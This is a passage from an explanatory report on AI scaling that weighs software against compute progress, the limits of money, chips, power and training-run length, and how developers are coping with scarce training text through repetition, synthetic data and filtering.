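Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, though one comparison suggests that the 2024 study overstated progress. The exponent β, which measures how quickly extra data reduce the loss, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments like Chinchilla's but about 0.04 in the 2024 study. If the experiments are right, the study's rate of progress in using data could be about nine times too high. Applying the same correction to the whole estimate would reduce a 2.7-fold yearly gain to a 1.1-fold one. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two results could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes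 the difference to the sizes of the models in its data. Anson Ho has nevertheless described the criticism as potentially devastating.

Post-training makes some estimates of software progress too low and others too high. The 2024 study measured only how well models predict text, so it missed the gains from reasoning training. Studies that use test scores include those gains but usually leave out the compute that produced them, which overstates software progress. Scher guesses that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for nearly all the models in that analysis. Grok 4 was an exception, and such exceptions matter more as developers scale up reinforcement learning. Developers can also train models specifically for popular tests, which raises scores more than it improves the models' other work.

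Distillation is harder to account for. As with DistilBERT, the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, and whether that is a mistake depends on the question. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, while Scher included them, reasoning that later developers can learn from existing models. Including them makes sense for measuring catch-up progress, but the resulting rate should not be used to predict how fast the best models will improve. Developers also often don't disclose distillation. Anson Ho thinks that even OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

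Better measurements wouldn't settle the question completely, because some gains need more than one input. In the earlier Shapley example, new methods alone added 10 points and new compute alone added 20, but together they added 40. The extra 10 points appear only when both change. The Shapley value splits them equally, which is a reasonable convention, not a measurable fact. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better methods help only while there is enough training compute to use them.

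Compute also helps researchers find better methods. According to Tadepalli, Whitfill and colleagues attribute 46% of the growth in time horizons to algorithms and the other 54% to compute. But in their model, algorithms improve because companies invest in compute, so time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of compute. Counting the algorithmic progress that would not have happened without it, compute's contribution in the model is much larger than 54%.

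### Where the studies agree

None of these studies finds that compute or software alone accounts for almost all the progress over the whole period since 2012. Software seems to have improved faster than hardware. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, which is slower than every central estimate of software progress, though only slightly slower than those from small experiments. Compute could match or outpace software mainly because companies spent so much more on it.

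The studies of existing models also suggest that software matters most for matching known results with less compute, and compute matters most for setting records. They found that compute's share of progress grew over time in both image recognition and language models. But that trend may not have lasted. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to their data, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. In February 2026, Anson Ho observed that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

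## Can hardware growth continue?

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, mainly because developers keep spending more. The large technology companies' capital spending has been rising about 70% a year. At that rate it would exceed today's world output in roughly ten years, so its growth has to slow before then.

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several limits would allow in 2030:

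| Limit | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electric power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the cluster | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chips. It assessed technical feasibility and mostly set aside whether anyone would pay for such a run.

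Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (September 2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, is the latest full revision and has a slightly lower figure. It extends current trends to training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP on clusters costing more than $100 billion. In November 2026 Epoch AI still expected the growth in computing, cost and power to continue through 2030. If the largest pre-training runs now use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Mohri and colleagues estimate, reaching 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 3.8-fold a year, so the forecast already leaves room for a modest slowdown.

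### Money

In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Capital spending, or capex, pays for long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The four plans add up to about $740 billion. Analysts' average forecast for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

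The companies' income hasn't kept up with their spending. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared capex with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests any, at these four companies and Oracle. Since 2023, capex had grown about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%, so capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. On the same trends, Alphabet would start spending more than it took in around early 2027, and Meta later that year. Both reached that point sooner, with negative free cash flow by the end of October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*.

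These companies are still profitable. Accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over its working life, so a company can report a profit in a year when more cash goes out than comes in. But to keep increasing their capital spending, the companies now have to use up savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder.

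The same five companies have also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, about $1.3 trillion of it in leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Stanciuc notes that some of the leases run for 30 years, that each company counts differently, and that part of the money isn't for data centres, so the total does not represent four years of AI spending at the 2026 rate. The bank Morgan Stanley separately counted roughly $3 trillion in commitments for seven companies, on top of $770 billion in debt and leases already on their balance sheets, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

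OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and they can't pay for the planned expansion out of profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic got around this. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google TPU systems, which will draw more than a gigawatt of power, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The unprotected $4.5 billion, which is repaid last, pays 8.5%.

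Investors lent another $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in yearly revenue when it announced the expansion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

 

That conclusion will probably hold for a year or two, but these deals are weaker evidence about 2029. The guarantees come from suppliers that profit from the expansion, so a downturn would reduce their sales just as they had to cover other companies' debts. The risk is also concentrated in OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies have yet to fulfil, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. So far, the two developers' revenue has grown fast enough to reassure lenders. OpenAI's rose from a yearly rate of $13 billion to over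 $40 billion in the 12 months to August 2026, according to Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

### Chips and memory

Spending more money increases computing power only if factories can make the chips. Besides a processor, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to connect the memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that memory and packaging, rather than processors, limited the output of AI chips in 2025.

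Memory seems to have become scarcer since then. DRAM, the type of memory in these stacks, has only three big suppliers, according to an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies cited in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). Blockworks' financial newsletter *Friday Charts* reports that DRAM prices rose tenfold in a year. Hourly GPU rental prices also rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

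A shortage like this raises prices before it stops growth. Companies still get more chips, but each dollar buys less computing power than it otherwise would, which could offset some of the usual 49% yearly improvement. High prices also encourage manufacturers to expand, but expansion is slow. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading a chip factory takes about two years and building an advanced new one takes four to five. A new factory whose planning began in late 2026 would therefore hardly affect supply before 2031.

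In 2024, Epoch AI expected that by 2030 manufacturers would make enough chips for one developer to train a model on 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Companies had bought only about 20 million in total by the end of 2025, so even the low end requires a lot of growth.

### Power and building time

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a giant training run by scaling up from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta's 16,000 chips needed about 27 megawatts, counting cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030. Using 8-bit numbers would double efficiency again, and running three times as long would cut the power needed to a third. Together these changes divide the power needed by 24, so the run would need about 200 times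 Meta's 27 megawatts, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

The largest AI data centres were approaching 1 gigawatt in late 2026. The power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace it would reach 6 gigawatts in early 2029. Computing power per site has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

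Supplying so much electricity is hard. The largest power plant in the United States, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts, and most plants' output is already promised to other customers. But developers can build their own gas generators, use solar panels with batteries, or split a training run between sites on different grids. They can also afford to pay a lot for power. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the power infrastructure for a large run to cost only about 40% as much as the GPUs. In a 2025 revision, it concluded that power was unlikely to hold back training before 2028 and that developers could probably solve the problem after that.

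Events since then mostly support this view. The 2024 forecast allowed about 30 gigawatts for all AI data centres in the United States in 2030. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and internally forecasts at least 10 in 2027.

Building time may matter more than electricity supply. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the largest data centres of early 2028 are already under construction. The biggest that Epoch AI lists is Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents planned for January 2028. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling every seven months from 1.5 million in November 2026, it would reach 6 million by then. Growth at the largest sites will therefore probably slow, unless a company builds very quickly, as xAI did when it completed the first stage of Colossus 1 in 122 days.

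### The length of training runs

Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and this source will probably dry up first. A developer who starts a run earlier gets more computing time but is stuck with older chips and methods. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date, and the run starts T years before it. If chips and methods together improve at a rate g, the useful computation is proportional to

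T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. If software progress is threefold a year and hardware becomes 1.35 times as cost-effective each year, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 14 months.

The answer depends heavily on the rate of software progress, which is disputed. The best length would be almost 16 months at the 1.6-fold rate from small experiments, but less than five months at the tenfold rate that is Anson Ho's best guess.

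Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. On that trend, they would reach the limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. After that, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster or spread runs over more sites.

Delays inside the cluster also limit the size of training runs, because updates to the model happen one after another and each takes a minimum amount of time however many chips share the work. But Epoch AI estimates that this limit is at least 30 times the size of the runs it projects for 2030, so developers are unlikely to reach it this decade.

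### When the leading laboratories run out of room

The leading laboratories have been able to grow faster than the world's supply of chips because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Later figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) are similar, at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic, together 18% of the roughly 16 million then in operation.

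They can increase their share without anyone making more chips. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI. But a share can't exceed 100%. In Epoch AI's example, the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year:

- After 2.5 years it is 20% × (4/3)^2.5 ≈ 41%.
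- After five years it is 20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%.

Developers will run out of room to increase their share sooner if others grow as fast. The five leading developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI, had about 38% of the world total at the end of 2025. If all five grew a third faster than the world total, their combined share would pass 80% by the middle of 2028.

From then on, the leading laboratories' computing power could grow only about as fast as total chip output. For it to keep quadrupling every year while chips improve by 49% a year, the world would have to increase its spending about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach roughly $7 trillion in 2029, more than 6% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

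### Fast growth to 2030, or a slowdown before then?

The best argument for continued growth is that much of the necessary hardware is already on the way. If Hyperion opens on schedule and runs at 40% of its top 8-bit speed for nine months, it could do about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A single site could therefore come close to Epoch AI's projection for 2030 more than a year early. Meta might not want to use the whole site on one model for that long, but developers could shift a lot of computing power from other work to training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that such a shift could sustain fivefold growth in training runs for another year or two even if total investment slowed.

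That estimate comes from an essay that otherwise makes a strong case for a slowdown, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Investors don't know how much a much larger cluster will earn, so they prefer to expand in steps and check the results before paying for the next one. Each step takes longer as the sums grow:

| Investment | What the developer has to wait for | Typical wait |
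|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of new chips | Half a year |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

On average, every tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI's computing hardware was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. With the longer waits, that date moves to about 2035.

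The first year went against this forecast, since OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026. Some projects have also moved faster than the essay predicted. It gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, though that may refer to a later stage of the site. But the argument is mainly about the next tenfold increase, which companies have barely begun to pay for.

Financial analysts expect a slowdown too. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capital spending at the big cloud companies rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying roughly flat until 2030. These forecasts call for some caution, because at the start of 2026 analysts underestimated that year's spending by about a third. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that a scale-up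 like the one in the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

Fast growth until about 2028 seems likely, given what is already under construction. Growth in 2029 and 2030 depends much more on whether AI revenue keeps rising fast enough for investors to pay for another large expansion.

### If spending stops growing

Flat spending would still add computing power, because companies would keep buying chips every year and each year's chips would be better. Vanguard's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that computing power added each year rises in line with capex and with the 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, and that no chips wear out:

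| Year | Capex | Added (million H100-equivalents) | Total at year end | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.42 trillion | 13 | 20 | 3× |
| 2026 | $0.78 trillion | 37 | 57 | 2.9× |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 78 | 135 | 2.4× |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 127 | 263 | 1.9× |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 174 | 436 | 1.7× |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 282 | 719 | 1.6× |

Spending hardly changes after 2027, but the world's computing power still grows more than fivefold over the following three years. If performance per dollar improved by only 30% a year, closer to its longer-term rate, the total in 2030 would be about 440 million and still growing about 1.5-fold a year.

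The real numbers would be lower because companies retire old chips, and expensive memory or a shortage of electricity could lower them further. Even if chips stopped improving, another year of purchases at the 2027 level would increase the world's computing power by more than half from where it stood at the end of 2027.

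## Will AI developers run out of training data?

Computing power may keep growing for years, but people don't write much more text from one year to the next. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while Epoch AI finds that training compute grows fivefold a year. If developers follow the Chinchilla scaling rule and increase model size and data in equal proportion, they need √5, or about 2.2, times as much text each year. At that rate, demand will eventually catch up with supply.

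### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?*, which is that the world has the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They estimated the raw amount of public text, removed what is too poor to train on, and scaled up the rest because a model can learn from the same text more than once.

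Their 2022 estimate was much lower, at about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and they expected developers to use it all by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text can be better than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can train on the same text several times raised it by another factor of two to five.

Villalobos and colleagues combined two forecasts of demand. One extended the past growth of training datasets, and the other estimated how much text future training compute would need. They gave an 80% chance that a single model would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take 6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They estimated 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which they expected developers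 to reach in 2028.

The estimate leaves out private messages because they raise legal problems and belong to many competing companies. It also leaves out images, video and synthetic data.

### Why overtraining brings the limit nearer

Developers often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call overtraining, to make it cheaper to run. By the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 30% more compute than Chinchilla's did, but the model would then need half as much compute to process each token.

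That model would have roughly 100 tokens per parameter, five times the usual ratio. For a fixed amount of training compute, overtraining by a factor of k multiplies the text needed by √k. Fivefold overtraining therefore needs 2.2 times as much text, which is about one year's growth in demand. Hundredfold overtraining needs ten times as much, or nearly three years' growth. The forecasts by Villalobos and colleagues move from 2028 without overtraining to 2027 with fivefold overtraining and 2025 with hundredfold. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was overtrained about tenfold.

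Their simple model of costs and revenues suggested that hundredfold overtraining could be profitable if demand for AI was strong enough. In their September 2026 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han wrote that leading AI models are up to 100 times overtrained, because developers want to save compute on both reinforcement learning and serving customers.

### Where things stand in 2026

Developers that publish their dataset sizes still train on far fewer than 300 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot trained a model on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot then trained it on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other media to make Kimi K2.5, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Flash and Pro, trained on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens.

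| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.3 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | about 30 trillion, partly images and other media |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |

DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are 11% of the central estimate of 300 trillion, or a third of the low estimate. The amount of training text grew about 2.7-fold a year from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1, but only about 1.45-fold a year from Llama 3.1 to DeepSeek-V4. A model will use 300 trillion tokens around 2032 if the slower pace continues, or in late 2028 if growth returns to the earlier pace. These figures are consistent with the forecast so far, although its earliest dates now look unlikely for these developers.

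The leading American companies may be in quite a different position, but they don't publish their figures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so by the formula C ≈ 6ND, its pre-training took about 10²⁵ FLOP. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest current runs use about 50 times as much. Without overtraining, a run of that size would need about 40 trillion tokens. With tenfold overtraining it would need 130 trillion, and with hundredfold 410 trillion, which is more than the whole central estimate. If Patel and Han are right about how heavily the very largest runs are overtrained, those runs must already depend heavily on repeated or synthetic text.

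Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much of its 33 trillion tokens is distinct human writing, either. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that the company didn't name its datasets.

### Repeating the same text

A developer who runs out of new text can still improve a model by making it bigger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. The larger model would also be expensive to run.

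The other simple option is to go through the text again. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out how much repetition is worth. They replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number:

D_eff = U × (1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* measures how slowly repetition loses its value. They found R* ≈ 15.4. Four passes are then worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times as much text, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16.4 times as much.

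The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a benefit from training on the same text more than once. To make the data last even longer, developers need ways to get more out of each pass through it than researchers expected in 2024.

Kim and colleagues looked for such methods by training models on only 200 million tokens of web text, as if text were scarce and compute unlimited. With the usual settings, too many passes over the text made the models overfit and perform worse. Larger models didn't help much either, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

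The usual settings caused the problem. Weight decay, a standard technique, shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. Most developers set weight decay to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that their biggest models needed about 30 times as much. With that change, larger models were consistently better, and extrapolating the trend gave an estimated loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

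Training several separate networks and averaging their predictions worked better still. Three networks of 300 million parameters achieved a lower loss than predicted for a single, infinitely large network, perhaps because each network picks up on different patterns in the same text. Kim and colleagues estimated that combining all these methods could match the ordinary recipe, which already included repetition, with 5.17 times less text. If demand for text grows 2.2-fold a year, that saving would offset about two years of growth.

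An infinite number of infinitely large networks is not a practical product, but Kim and colleagues trained one small network to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit. They also tried repetition and averaging on mathematical text, where 4 billion tokens gave better results than ordinary training on 73 billion. The main uncertainty is whether these methods work at larger scale, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 165,000 times as much text as they used in their main experiments.

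Muennighoff's formula can't describe overfitting, because in it another pass never does any harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where P is a constant and N is the number of parameters. Overfitting gets worse with more passes, with a larger model and with less distinct text. Strong weight decay reduced P by about 70%, which helps explain why Kim and colleagues needed so much of it.

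They then tested the advice that each formula gives for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better:

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.7 billion | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.95 billion | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

With half the compute, following the Chinchilla formula meant training a smaller model for eight passes over the data, which gave a perplexity of 19.0. Following the formula with twice that compute produced a worse model.

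*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a further gain from hiding random tokens in the input during part of the training, which makes it harder for the model to memorise passages. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text, or roughly four months of growth in demand, but each training step took more compute.

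All of these results come from small models, and larger ones may benefit less from repetition. Extrapolating from their fit, Qin and colleagues conclude that four passes are right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and that bigger or more overtrained models should make fewer. Their formula implies that, for a model the size of Chinchilla, endless repetition would be worth only about 60% more text. The exact figure is unreliable because it relies on a hundredfold extrapolation in model size. But if the trend holds, repetition will help least in the training runs that need the most text.

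### Making new text

Developers usually produce synthetic text by giving a language model real material to work from. The simplest method is to have it rewrite web pages in another style, such as questions and answers. Qin and colleagues cite one study in which this made training about three times faster, and another in which a mixture with about 30% rewritten text made it five to ten times faster. But by their own extrapolation, paraphrasing gives no useful gain to models with 7 billion parameters or more. These findings may be compatible, because a model that reaches a given loss sooner won't necessarily reach a lower loss in the end.

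A more ambitious method is synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes:

1. A program searches the training text for pairs of documents on similar subjects.
2. Developers train a model to write one document of each pair when given the other.
3. The model does this for the whole collection, and developers add the new documents to the training text.

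The model has to identify what a document is about and then write something different on the same theme. In tests with models of 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, training on these new documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement from having 20 times as much real text. No stronger model wrote the documents, so the gain didn't come from copying one.

Synthetic data are most reliable where a computer can check them, as in reinforcement learning. If a checker discards a model's wrong solutions, the rest are better than its average output, so training on them can improve the model. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought mathematics and coding were among the few areas where synthetic data had clearly improved models. Moonshot later generated a large number of tool-use tasks to train Kimi K2.

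Essays and historical explanations are much harder to check automatically. Patel and Han consider it an open question how far synthetic text can replace new text in general pre-training. They point out that if it can't, the main source of pre-training progress will eventually stall, though they have no particular evidence that this is happening.

### Model collapse

Training models on the output of other models can also make them worse. For example, a program might estimate the average and spread of people's heights from 100 measurements, generate 100 new heights from these estimates, and repeat the process with those. If it measures spread by the variance, calculated as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round. After 100 rounds, it is 37% of the original, and very tall and very short people have almost disappeared from the data.

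Something similar can happen to language models. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced nonsense, a decline the researchers called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

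The effect depends on discarding the real data. If half of the heights in each round were new real measurements, the expected variance would settle at about 99% of its true value. Shumailov and colleagues also found only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that year that developers normally add synthetic text to their existing data instead of replacing it. They proved that, in a simple statistical model, the error grows without limit if each generation's data replace the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value if the data accumulate. Their experiments with small language models gave similar results.

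Complete collapse therefore seems unlikely at companies that keep their older data and check what they add. The web is a bigger worry, because new pages increasingly contain synthetic text that nobody has checked or labelled. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced, automatically generated text before training V4. Such filtering protects the model, but it means the supply of useful text grows more slowly than the web.

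### Blocked sites and copyright

Developers can also lose access to existing text. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that, within about a year, sites had closed off roughly 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and over 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

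A robots.txt file is only a request, and blocking a crawler doesn't delete the copies that companies already have. The restrictions mostly affect new text, but they are especially common on news sites and other good sources, so they probably reduce the quality and coverage of training data more than its quantity.

Copyright cases have so far made text more expensive but not unavailable to developers. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. A book of 100,000 words has about 125,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens at that price would cost $24 billion. The settlement was over piracy, and buying a book costs far less. Still, if courts required similar payments for training in general, developers could hardly afford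 to use the whole web.

### People learn from far less

Children learn to speak and reason from far less language than AI models are trained on. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay by Dwarkesh Patel of the Dwarkesh Podcast, centres on this gap. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Patel estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, close to a million times as much. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the ratio is about 165,000 to one.

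Patel argues that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that it isn't clear they learn much more from each example than they did a few years ago. Teaching a model a new office skill can take example answers from hundreds of experts, and in reinforcement learning a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. Patel also answers several common explanations for the gap:

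- **Evolution did the pre-training.** The human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the parameters of a trained network. Evolution more likely supplied good rules for learning.
- **People also learn from their senses.** Blind and deaf people miss a great deal of this information and are just as intelligent.
- **The brain is bigger.** By the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less text to reach the same loss. With the corrected constants, the saving for a model like Chinchilla is closer to sevenfold.

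*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which came out before Patel's essay, takes the opposite view, arguing that most such comparisons are between a person with years of experience and an untrained network. In one experiment, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 when researchers disguised objects such as ladders and monsters. Trained language models can also learn quickly, for instance by picking up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in the prompt.

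According to the essay, some systems already learn from little experience by practising inside a learned simulation. EfficientZero V2 beat the human average on a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play, but did badly at some games that require long exploration. In the comments, Steven Byrnes objected that simulated practice is still practice, and that no existing program could learn to drive in 30 hours even after 18 years of general experience.

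Readers on the Dwarkesh Podcast site pointed out that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so the amount of text needed to reach a certain loss is an odd basis for comparing the two. This is a good objection to the million-fold figure. But Patel's stronger point is that a model already trained on most of the web still needs many examples of each new skill, and the objection doesn't explain that.

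Another reader thought that AI researchers should build on the strengths of current models instead of worrying that the models learn inefficiently. Patel largely agrees that inefficient learning can be worthwhile, since a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of conversations. But this works best for common tasks, for which developers can collect plenty of examples.

Researchers still dispute the size of the gap, but its existence is a reason to doubt that the supply of text sets a hard limit on what AI can do. In *More learning, less data*, Albert Gu argues that human learning proves some better combination of architecture and training method is possible. Nobody has found it yet. According to the LessWrong essay, most improvements will probably need more computation for each example, and computation is the fastest-growing input.

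### A slowdown or a stop?

Forethought concluded in September 2026 that data shortages would slow AI progress but not halt it. Limited text is already reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs. Progress in 2025 would probably have been faster with more text on the internet, but reinforcement learning made up for the shortage.

Forethought is more concerned about data quality. Until now, developers have mostly improved their data by filtering the web for good human work or paying experts to produce it. This gets harder as the data approach the quality of the best human work, because there is no better human work to collect. AI systems would have to produce better examples themselves, which takes a lot of computation.

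Developers can train models on data that is better than what people produce. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so people can already build tasks on which a model learns to outperform them. A model can also think about a question for a long time, and developers can then train it to give the same answer quickly. Forethought therefore expects progress to slow rather than stop when data quality passes the human level, with each later step perhaps taking 50% longer than it otherwise would.

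New methods create a similar problem. Today's models learned about the transformer from a huge number of papers, tutorials and programs that people have written on it. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such material would exist for it, and developers would have to generate some or find a way for models to learn from much less.

Forethought estimates that these problems are unlikely to more than double the time AI systems would need to make a long series of rapid improvements to their own software. This assumes that the problems slow each improvement about as much as the last. That is plausible in mathematics and programming, where checking answers stays fairly easy, but less certain in fields such as medicine or business strategy, where it may take years to confirm that an answer is better.

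Other shortages are easier to fix with money. If 1,000 people in a profession recorded their work for four months, developers would have more than 300 years of experience to train on. But companies may refuse to share such recordings, since many now buy AI services on the promise that the developer will never train on their data. Forethought expects high prices and exclusive contracts to persuade some of them, but acknowledges that distrust, employees' resistance and legal barriers could cause delays.

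## Can refinements continue, and can AI itself supply them?

So far, refinements have come from researchers with ideas and computers to test them on. A researcher thinks of a change to the architecture or the training method, writes the code, trains a small model with it and compares the result with a well-tuned baseline. If the change helps, the team tries it on bigger models, where many changes fail. Anson Ho of Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that lots of improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

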